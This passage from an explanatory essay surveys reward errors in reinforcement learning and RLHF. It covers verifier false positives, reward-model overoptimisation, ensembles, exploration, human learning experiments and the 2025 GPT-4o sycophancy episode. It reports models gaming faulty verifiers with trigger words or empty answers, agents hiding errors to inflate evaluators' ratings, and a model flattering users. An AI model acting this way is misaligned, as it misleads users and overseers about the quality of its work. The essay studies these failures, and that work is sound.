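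The models usually kept using the trigger but combined it with correct working. The faulty verifier then gave every answer a 1, so the training steps that used it had no effect, and the model learned from the accurate steps. This is a practical version of the remedy Everitt and colleagues proposed for false signals, since the model gets information from a source that doesn't share the fault.

### How real verifiers err

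Whether false positives or false negatives are the bigger problem in practice also depends on how often each occurs. Gupta and Joshi collected measurements for several kinds of verifier. The last column shows J, calculated from their figures.

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based checker, mathematics | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier, same mathematics problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
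| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak language model applying a list of criteria, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| The same, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers, often because of an unexpected format. On general science questions, they rejected between 42% and 65% of right answers. Programming tests tend to accept wrong answers, because a few tests can't cover every case. An automated attacker found wrong solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. But in one study, 62% of tests written by language models rejected a correct solution.

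Language models used as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers, but AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a verifier's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on its type.

Every verifier in the table has J well above zero, which in theory is good enough when errors are random. But some judges have faults that a model can find. Llama-3-70B approved responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase about 81% of the time on average, compared with 6% for OpenAI's o1. In one training run with a vulnerable judge, 94% of the model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

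Plesner and colleagues saw a less extreme case. They replaced their programming tests with a judge, a small language model that predicted the test results. The trained model's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score peaked at 0.871. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the right answers, but the small judge accepted more wrong answers. They ran only one experiment with each judge, and the judges may have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that false positives caused the decline.

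Error rates measured before training can therefore be misleading, because they are based on answers the model gives before it learns from the verifier. For the verifier that accepted "python", the false-positive rate started low and rose as the model learned to use the word.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and most used mathematics problems. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several important results come from a single run. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that trained a model with a faulty verifier on long agentic tasks, although such tasks probably offer more ways to get undeserved reward.

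The reliance on Qwen is a particular problem because Qwen models can improve even when the rewards contain no information. In one study, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already been trained on many of the test questions, in which case a rising score may be weak evidence about the verifier.

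## Experiments: learned models of human preference

No simple program can check whether a summary is clear or a reply is helpful. For tasks like these, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a *reward model* to predict which answer people would prefer. They then use those predictions as rewards to train a language model, so errors in the predictions distort its training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

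### Fitting scores to comparisons

Each item of training data contains a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer someone preferred. The reward model gives each answer y a score r(y), and the standard Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a prediction:

probability that people prefer y₂ to y₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(y₂) − r(y₁)]).

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

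The comparisons only determine the scores of answers similar to those that people compared, and the network extrapolates to the rest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep raising the score for length past the point where it helps. A language model trained on these scores then writes longer and longer answers, moving towards those whose scores are least reliable.

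Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show in *Helping or Herding?* that training data only loosely determines what a reward model learns. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, which set a network's starting values and the data it sees. The 25 were almost equally accurate on new comparisons similar to those in the training data. For summarisation, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 summaries, they gave their highest scores to different summaries more than half the time. The disagreement grew after a language model was trained against one of them.

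### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring this effect with human judges would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose score counted as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised against the proxies using reinforcement learning and *best-of-N* selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

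They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-N it is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for its square root, they found that the change in true reward fits

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-N, and
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning.

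Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly errors in the proxy erode it. The best-of-N formula was chosen using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions were then confirmed up to N = 60,000.

Under the best-of-N formula, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 answers. Beyond that, sampling more answers yields higher proxy scores but lower true reward. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies predicted little better than chance.

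Because ordinary noise can't explain the fall, Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers outside the range of the training data, some of which the proxy greatly overrates. If the true rewards and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, the optimizer's curse makes the chosen answers worse than their scores suggest, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

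Their design treats the gold model's labels as correct by definition, so it leaves out the errors human raters make when they prefer an answer that only appears to be what they want.

### What later work has added

A 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues also found this rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, according to *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026).

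Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

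The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and no method can do better than picking the best relevant one among them. This limit rises very slowly, from 3.9σ to 5.4σ as pM grows from a thousand to a million.

The experiment tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward. Growth in proportion to log M accounted for 99.0%, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two for that proxy. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

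The theorem limits how much true reward can rise but doesn't predict that it will fall. In the proof, the reward model gives an average score to any answer it has no information about, so optimising it harder never lowers true reward. This ideal agent gains less than it could because it underrates excellent answers that nobody compared. Real reward models also give very high scores to some poor, unfamiliar answers, and these overestimates make true reward fall.

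### Taking the low estimate

The theory of learning from fixed data suggests lowering the most uncertain scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* by training five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

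Suppose five reward models give answer A scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all five give answer B a score of 1.5. A ranks higher on the average score, by 2 to 1.5, because of one outlying score. B ranks higher on the lowest score, by 1.5 to 1, and on the average minus half the variance, by 1.5 to 0.

The experiments followed the gold-model design. In some, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human raters. With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles achieved up to 30% more true reward than a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when they were noisy. True reward did not fall with the two pessimistic methods. It fell with the plain average when labels were noisy, but the plain average still beat single models, so some of the gain came from averaging out noise and not from pessimism.

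In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic ensembles reduced the fall in true reward, but preventing it also required a small penalty on KL divergence. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered true reward considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and found smaller benefits from combining reward models. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by best-of-N selection with a single large reward model beat the original model's 85.3% of the time, as scored by a still larger reward model. Averaging five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90%. Taking the lowest score was generally worse than the other ways of combining scores, so diversity among the reward models mattered more than pessimism.

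Even the diverse ensembles shared errors. A language model trained to be helpful wrote about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and led them to leave out numbers. All five reward models gave these habits high scores, so even the lowest score was too high. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the answers to regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

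Ensembles also take more memory and computing time, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that use less of both, such as several scoring layers on one shared network.

### Caution in choosing among many answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimate doubt with one reward model and a small extra network. Their method, called caution, has three steps:

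1. Collect typical answers from the language model and train the extra network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on them.
2. For each new answer, measure how badly the network reproduces those features. The error tends to be large when the answer is unusual.
3. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, then choose the answer with the highest result.

They tested caution on reasoning questions with known answers, so they could measure true reward by correctness, without a gold model. They trained the extra network only on prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

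| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both (caution) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution raised the best accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. On one question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. On another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th to first, so caution can also undo a pessimistic error when the underrated answer is an ordinary one. Some of the benefit may come from formatting, since the long answer also ignored the required format.

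On the two harder sets, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical answer. This is more a sign of how bad the reward model's scores were on those sets than of how good caution is.

Too much caution also loses good answers. In a separate GSM8K test, the best accuracy was 82.1% with a penalty weight of 0.8 and 81.3% when the penalty replaced the reward model completely. The method of measuring uncertainty matters more. When the extra network learned to reproduce the features of a random network instead, the penalty alone reached at most 77.0%, below the reward model's 78.9% without a penalty. Selecting answers by that penalty must have excluded some correct ones that the reward model would have selected.

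Yu and colleagues make a similar criticism of a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the original model's. That method's accuracy doesn't fall as N grows, but they report that it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. One of the critics, Block, also worked on the 2025 method.

### Optimism when people can give new feedback

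Caution is named in contrast to curiosity, a method that *adds* the same kind of prediction error to the reward so that an agent explores. Like other optimistic rules, curiosity suits an agent that can learn from the results.

Many developers collect new comparisons during training, usually by sampling pairs of answers from the current model. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and show that it can miss the best answer. Suppose the original model gives the best answer to a prompt once in 100,000 tries, and this answer's reward is 0.5 higher than the usual one's. Training subtracts from the reward a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the original model. With β = 0.01, the penalty for always giving the best answer would be 0.01 × ln 100,000, or about 0.12, which is much less than the 0.5 gain. But at two samples per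 round, the answer takes about 50,000 rounds to appear once, and people can't compare it with other answers until it does.

They prove that, for some original models, passive exploration has a substantial chance of staying at least 1/8 short of the best result for ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 260 rounds when β is 0.02 and about 134,000 when β is 0.01. This is another case of lock-in, caused by an answer that the model hardly ever tries.

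XPO, a method by Xie and colleagues, compares an answer from the current model with one from the original model in each round. It then trains on all the comparisons so far, with an added term that lowers the probability of the original model's answers. This shifts probability towards answers the original model seldom gives, as if their reward were higher than the evidence shows. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a nearly optimal policy efficiently under certain conditions, even if the original model rarely gives good answers. In a preliminary experiment, it matched other methods with much less preference data. Two papers from about the same time, by Cen and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, added similar bonuses and also found benefits.

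New feedback should also correct overestimates. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that retraining the reward model k times during reinforcement learning raises the final true reward by β × d × log k, but they derived this from simplifying assumptions and didn't test it. XPO's guarantee likewise assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward, apart from random noise.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

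People often judge an agent's work from a report, a log or a screenshot. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when an agent trains on ratings like these. For any policy,

average rating = average true reward + average overestimation − average underestimation.

A policy can therefore improve its rating without doing better work. It can make evaluators overrate the work, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*. It can also spend effort showing evaluators how good the work is, so that they underrate it less. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* if it lowers the true reward.

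Suppose an agent installs software, succeeds half the time, and is rated by someone who reads only the log. A success that leaves the log empty is worth 10, but the evaluator rates it 6. A failure with a visible error is worth 0 and is rated 0. If the agent hides the error, the failure is worth −2 because it wastes the user's time, but the log is empty, so the evaluator rates it 6. A success with a detailed report is worth 8 because the report clutters the log, and the evaluator rates it 8.

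| Policy | True reward | Overestimation | Underestimation | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quiet successes, visible errors | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Quiet successes, hidden errors | 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Detailed successes, visible errors | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Detailed successes, hidden errors | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Relative to the policy in the top row, hiding errors is deceptive inflation and writing detailed reports is overjustification. Training on the ratings favours the policy in the bottom row, which does both and has the lowest true reward.

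Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the highest rating isn't truly the best, it must have at least one of the two faults relative to the best policy. This follows from the equation, because a policy with a lower true reward can match or exceed the best policy's rating only through more overestimation or less underestimation.

The same equation implies that the true reward lost is at most the overestimation gained plus the underestimation removed. Overjustification can therefore add to this limit at most the amount by which evaluators underrate the *best* policy, but deceptive inflation can add as much as they overrate *any* policy the agent might find. Buckman and colleagues found the same asymmetry for a single choice. Exploration makes the problem worse here, because it gives the agent more chances to discover that hiding errors is rewarded.

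### Means valued as ends

Even evaluators who see everything can mislead a reward model, because people often choose something for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and want to be healthy. In the second case, a reward model that assumes she likes vegetables overrates a means to an end.

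They show how much harm this can do using an agent with three states. The reward is 0 per step for waiting, −1 for preparing, and a large amount M for reaching the goal. Each time the agent tries to stop waiting, it succeeds with probability ε. While preparing, it can stay there or move to the goal, and after the goal it has to wait again.

Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average of 0.97 per step, which is the best possible. Suppose also that the learned reward is correct except that it scores preparing as +1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, always moving on earns an average of 0.99 per step and preparing forever earns 1. The agent therefore prepares forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

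In general, the agent gets stuck if the score for preparing is above both 0 and εM/(1 + ε), provided the other scores are correct. Marklund and colleagues use a score of M/20, which is high enough when ε is below 1/19. The required score shrinks towards zero as the goal becomes harder to revisit.

A pessimistic error would have to be far larger to do harm here. In the numerical example, overestimating the reward for preparing by 2 was enough to ruin the policy, but the agent would give up on the goal only if its learned reward were too low by more than 99.

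More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Marklund and colleagues consider people who compare single steps partly by the future reward they expect from each. The standard fitting method then learns the long-run value of each situation instead of its immediate reward, even with unlimited comparisons. Every member of an ensemble trained on the same comparisons would learn the same thing, so using the lowest of their scores would be no safer.

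There is some evidence of the problem outside the three-situation example. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned the game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. It had to climb a ladder to get a key, but the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent stayed there. Marklund and colleagues expect similar behaviour wherever the goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat. They give the hypothetical case of an AI therapist that keeps a patient practising short exercises because a cured patient would leave. However, their theorem covers only the three-situation example, and they say real reward models are unlikely to match its definition of the error exactly. A developer would also probably notice an agent standing on a ladder and correct the reward, though the agent might then get stuck at another step towards the goal.

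## Studies of people and the argument from evolution

Like the simulated agents, people often learn what an option is worth only by choosing it, so psychologists can test whether pessimistic errors outlast optimistic ones in people too. Christiano's essay also applies his claim about reward errors to the evolution of people and other animals.

### Good beans that players avoided

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, asked 88 students to stay alive in a computer game by eating beans. The 36 beans varied in shape and number of speckles. Good ones added 10 units of energy, bad ones took away 10, and every turn used up 1 unit whether the player ate or not. Each bean appeared three times, and players discovered its effect only if they ate it. Afterwards they sorted beans into good and bad without any feedback.

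Players mistook 39% of the good beans for bad ones, but only 23% of the bad beans for good ones. During the game they ate fewer bad beans with each round, while the share of good beans they ate stayed about the same. The hot stove effect would produce this pattern, because a player who wrongly thinks a bean is bad stops eating it and never learns that it is good.

The pattern could also arise if people pay more attention to losses. To separate the two explanations, Fazio and colleagues ran another version with 208 students, using points instead of energy, and showed some players the result each rejected bean would have given. These players judged good and bad beans equally well, although they had just as much opportunity to dwell on the bad results. Their judgements were no more accurate overall than the other players', so the extra information seems to have changed the direction of people's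 errors more than the number.

A later experiment used false advice to induce the errors. Before playing, 75 students read advice about one kind of bean, supposedly from an earlier player, which was true for some students and false for others. Students who read false praise ate the beans, lost energy, and by the fourth encounter avoided them as often as students who had read a correct warning. Most students who read a false warning kept avoiding the beans and still misjudged them at the end. Each player met these beans 15 times. A player who believed the praise for three encounters would lose 30 units of energy, while one who obeyed the warning throughout would miss out on 150 (ignoring a cap of 100 on a player's energy).

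This is good evidence that people correct optimistic errors faster than pessimistic ones when the feedback is true. It is weaker evidence on which error is more dangerous, because the game was fairly forgiving. One bad bean could not kill a player who had plenty of energy, and the researchers fixed the order of the first 12 beans to make an early death from bad luck less likely. In real life, someone who overrates a poisonous mushroom may die from eating it before they can correct the error.

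The stakes affected how much people explored. When good beans gave 10 points and bad ones cost 2, players accepted 73% of the beans. When good beans gave 2 and bad ones cost 10, they accepted 63%. A player who cared only about the current bean should accept it if its chance of being good exceeds one in six in the first case and five in six in the second. The drop in acceptance was small compared with that change. The gap between players' knowledge of bad beans and of good ones was larger in the second case, but each good bean they missed was worth only 2 points.

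Players also judged most unfamiliar beans to be bad, even those midway in appearance between known good and known bad ones, and they still did so when shown the results for beans they rejected. Fazio and colleagues compare the players with a neural network that learned the same beans. When the network got results only for the beans it "ate", it recognised nearly all the bad beans but only 70% of the good ones. It made no mistakes when it got results for every bean. The network's errors on familiar beans accounted for its tendency to classify new ones as bad, but this wasn't true of the players. Lock-in can therefore occur without any special feature of human psychology, though people do seem to have some extra suspicion of new things.

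### Low expectations of untried options

Guo and Yu (2018), in *Why so gloomy?*, found similar pessimism about untried options in a bandit task. They had 107 students play 200 short games, each with 15 choices among four options whose chances of paying out stayed fixed throughout the game. The games came from four environments, some rich, where these chances averaged 0.67, and some poor, where they averaged 0.33. The students saw a sample of results from each environment before they started. After each game, 32 of the students estimated the chances for any options they had never tried. Their estimates were too low in three of the four environments and did not differ significantly between rich and poor ones.

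The students still earned nearly as much as the best possible strategy would have. Guo and Yu attribute this to low expectations compensating for two other faults. In the model that best predicted the students' choices, the learner wrongly assumes that the options keep changing, about once every three or four choices. The learner also follows a simple random rule that favours options with higher estimates, without working out what it could learn from each choice. In simulations, an agent with both faults earned the most when it expected too little from untried options.

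Suppose, for example, that an agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to the sixth power of its estimated reward. One option has an estimate of 0.8 and the other three are untried. The agent chooses the first option 49% of the time if it expects 0.67 from each untried option, and 96% of the time if it expects 0.4. If the 0.8 estimate is accurate, the agent with the lower expectation wastes fewer choices on options that are probably worse.

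The compensation was incomplete, since the students' expectations were higher than the level that would have earned the most. Guo and Yu also acknowledge that people may have avoided some options because they already thought badly of them, or thought worse of them after passing them over. They reply that neither possibility explains why the underestimates were larger in rich environments. That reply seems logically weak to me, because anyone who gives roughly the same low estimate everywhere will underestimate most where the true value is highest.

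### Learning more from results that confirm a choice

People also update their estimates unevenly. *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022) describes experiments in which people saw the results of both the option they chose and the one they rejected. They learned more when the chosen option did better than expected or the rejected one did worse, and less when the results counted against their choice.

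Lefebvre and colleagues found in simulations that this bias can increase total reward, even though it seems likely to cause lock-in. Their learner moves each estimate towards the latest reward by a step size α, as in Q-learning, but α is larger for confirming results than for disconfirming ones. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.65 and the other with probability 0.35. An unbiased learner's estimates settle around those values. If α is 0.35 for confirming results and 0.15 for disconfirming ones, the estimates usually settle near 0.8 and 0.2. The biased learner overrates the better option and underrates the worse one, so the gap between its estimates is twice as large.

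A wider gap between the estimated values of two options helps a learner whose choices are noisy. Under softmax, a common model of noisy choice, a learner with a moderate amount of noise picks the better option 82% of the time when the gap is 0.3 and 95% of the time when it is 0.6. Both estimates are wrong, but the errors widen the gap in favour of the better option.

The same bias can also strengthen a wrong ranking. If α is 0.45 for confirming results and 0.05 for the rest, a learner that initially prefers the worse option can settle on estimates of about 0.83 for it and 0.17 for the better one. It stays wrong for a long time even though it sees the rewards from both options on every trial. Full feedback removed the asymmetry in the bean game, but it does little to correct a learner that discounts results contradicting its choice.

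The benefit of biased learning depends on the level of noise, the length of the run and how random the choices are. Lefebvre and colleagues tuned the biased learner's learning rates to each noise level and compared it with a learner that averages all past rewards. Without noise, the averaging learner did about 0.2% better. At three increasing levels of noise, the biased learner did 1.6%, 4.6% and 5.5% better. The biased learner's advantage over an unbiased learner disappeared in very short runs and when choices were almost random. Reducing the noise would also provide the same benefit.

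Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that our ancestors often had to make quick, and therefore noisy, decisions, which may have favoured a strong bias. The simulations show that such a bias could have been useful, but they can't show that it evolved for this reason.

### Rich and poor environments

When learners see only the result of the option they choose, the best bias depends on how generous the environment is. Cazé and van der Meer showed this in 2013 for a learner that uses different values of α for good and bad surprises. On average, its estimate of an option that pays 1 with probability p settles at

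bp / (bp + 1 − p),

where b is the α for good surprises divided by the α for bad ones. The table uses this formula to calculate the gap between the estimates of two options.

| Chances of reward | Equal learning | Four times as much from good surprises | Four times as much from bad surprises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

An optimistic bias, which means learning more from good surprises, makes both estimates too high. In the poor environment, this widens the gap between them and makes a noisy chooser more likely to pick the better option. In the rich environment, both estimates end up close to 1, where the learner can hardly tell them apart, so it does better with a pessimistic bias, learning more from bad surprises.

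People don't seem to follow this pattern. According to Lefebvre and colleagues, two studies found that people's learning rates were similar whether rewards were common or rare. People can adjust in other ways, though. In *Affective bias as a rational response to the statistics of rewards and punishments*, participants learned more from whichever outcomes, good or bad, were more informative at the time.

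How much an agent should learn from bad surprises also depends on whether its environment changes. In simulations from *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, agents in a stable environment tended to earn more if they learned little from bad surprises. Agents in a changing environment did better if they learned a lot from them, since a run of bad surprises is often the first sign that a good option has got worse.

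Low expectations of untried options are pessimistic, and generous updates for chosen options are optimistic, but both tend to make people stick with what they have already chosen. Whether that is harmful depends on how good the choice was.

### Christiano's argument from evolution

Christiano's essay treats animals as reinforcement learning agents. Pleasure and pain are the reward signal, and reproductive success takes the place of the designer's standard, so "true reward" here has nothing to do with what is good for the animal. A pleasure that does nothing for reproduction is an optimistic error, and a pain that serves no purpose is a pessimistic one. The argument has four steps:

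1. An animal that found an easy source of useless pleasure would keep returning to it and leave fewer descendants.
2. Natural selection therefore favoured animals with safeguards, such as boredom and a dislike of pleasures that seem meaningless.
3. An animal that felt needless pain would mostly just avoid the cause. This usually cost it little, so selection did less to remove such pains.
4. People who try to create intense and lasting happiness now run into these safeguards, while nothing comparable obstructs the creation of suffering.

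Christiano concludes that great happiness is hard to create but probably possible, because the safeguards only had to stop our ancestors from finding loopholes.

Hunger provides a fairly well-understood example of a safeguard. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, a forum post, describes how the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, monitors food and glucose and influences the dopamine neurons involved in reward learning. Eating therefore becomes less rewarding as the body's need for food falls. But how brains generally achieve such control is, according to the post, one of the most important unsolved questions in the field. The example also doesn't show that selection did more to prevent useless pleasure than useless pain.

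The third step is the least secure. In the bean game, needless avoidance was harmful because it persisted and the beans were valuable. Christiano's argument works only if the wrongly punished behaviours are rare and replaceable, which won't be true of every food or companion an animal might avoid. One commenter said that curiosity and excitement encourage exploration. If these feelings evolved partly to make animals try things they would otherwise avoid, selection also produced safeguards against pessimistic errors.

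Commenters also disagreed about extreme pain. One argued that if strong and extreme pain cause the same avoidance, selection wouldn't favor the milder one. Another asked how pain severe enough to disable an animal could have evolved, since it should reduce the animal's chances of survival. One answer was that an animal in that much pain often had an injury it wouldn't have survived anyway.

People spend a great deal on art and luxuries that they could spend on raising more children, which was also an apparent counterexample to the second step. The reply was that modern wealth is too recent for selection to have responded. This may be right, but it makes the argument hard to test, because the same reply could explain away any useless pleasure that people still enjoy.

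### Rival explanations

Christiano names two other explanations and thinks both are partly right. The first is that an animal can quickly lose much more future reproduction than it can quickly gain. A predator can end all of it in a minute, and no single meal can add as much. Even a perfectly accurate reward signal would then make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, so this explanation requires no errors.

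The second explanation is that it is easier to injure an animal than to improve its life, so a random event is more likely to be bad than good. This explains why bad experiences are common, but not why they can be so intense. The main advantage of Christiano's explanation is that it accounts for boredom and the dislike of meaningless pleasure, which the other two do not.

Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle set out a third explanation, *error management theory*, in *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006). When one kind of mistake does more harm than another, selection favours a bias towards the less harmful one, even if this leads to more mistakes overall. Suppose fleeing does an animal 1 unit of harm and failing to flee from a real predator does 100. The animal should flee whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If the chance is 2%, it should flee even though 49 out of 50 flights will be unnecessary.

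Here the optimistic error does more harm, but the theory doesn't always favour pessimism. If trying something risks little and success is worth a lot, selection favours overestimating the chance of success. Haselton and Nettle apply this to courtship, arguing that men overestimate women's interest because a missed opportunity would have reduced their ancestors' reproductive success more than a rejection. The direction of the bias depends on how much harm each error does in a given situation, as in the theoretical examples with rare disasters and rare great successes.

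The students' suspicion of unfamiliar beans fits this theory if they inherited a rule from a world where eating the wrong thing did more harm than missing a meal. However, the experiment didn't test where the suspicion came from. An animal could also get the full benefit of caution by judging the probability of danger accurately and fleeing even when it is low, so the fact that one error does more harm than the other doesn't by itself explain why the animal's beliefs should be biased. Noisy decisions might explain the bias, as they did for confirmation bias.

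Error management also differs from Christiano's argument in that it concerns the costs of mistakes in situations the animal happens to meet. In Christiano's account, the animal seeks out its optimistic errors, which makes them more frequent.

### Pleasure that wears off

Another of Christiano's commenters suggested that hedonic adaptation limits both kinds of error. Hedonic adaptation is people's tendency to get used to good or bad circumstances, so that they respond more to changes than to their absolute situation. If their standard of comparison moves both up and down, neither undeserved pleasure nor undeserved pain should last long.

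This works for the feeling, but not necessarily for the choice. Suppose the lunch program subtracts a standard, initially 5, from each rating. It orders from the best restaurant, which gets an 8, and records +3. It then finds the restaurant that gives vouchers for ratings of 10. After many orders from there, the standard rises to 10, so another 10 counts as 0. The remembered +3 now looks better, and the program tries the best restaurant again. But its 8 now counts as −2, so the program goes back to the restaurant that gives vouchers.

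Adaptation made the program check an option it had abandoned, which could have corrected a pessimistic error in its estimates but could not correct the false signal. Boredom with a particular restaurant would have driven the program away from the vouchers, but also away from a restaurant that deserved its high ratings.

*The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) used simulations to study why people get used to good things and compare what they have with other standards. The simulated agents' rewards depended partly on habituation and comparison. Medical News Today's *humans desire to want more may serve an important purpose* reports that comparisons made the agents less happy but helped them learn faster. This supports the idea that dissatisfaction can help a learner, and gives a reason for adaptation to evolve other than blocking useless pleasure.

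But agents that constantly compared many similar options became dissatisfied and performed worse, according to Advanced Science News' *Always wanting more makes humans better learners*.

Some evidence suggests that human happiness also depends on expectations. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge had 75 people choose repeatedly between two cars to win points. They concluded that participants' moment-to-moment well-being depended on what they were learning rather than on the rewards themselves. This finding supports the commenter's premise, but the study doesn't test whether adaptation evolved to limit errors.

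A more direct test of Christiano's argument would compare how people adapt to improvements and to losses. If selection worked mainly against undeserved pleasure, people should get used to improvements faster and more completely than to equally large losses. The test would have to account for the first rival explanation, that losses matter more to reproduction, because it could produce the same result. The simulations by Dubey and colleagues don't settle this, and they left out boredom, one of the two safeguards Christiano's argument relies on.

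## Observation: systems in use

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew the true reward and could measure the effects of an error. Developers of a system in use rarely know it. They learn about errors from complaints, audits and their own tests, which reveal some errors more readily than others.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

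According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and user approval. The GPT‑4o update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the new signal probably increased it further because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

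The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users could overrate the same kind of flattering answer that had received too much reward in training. The expert testers were a more independent source of evidence.

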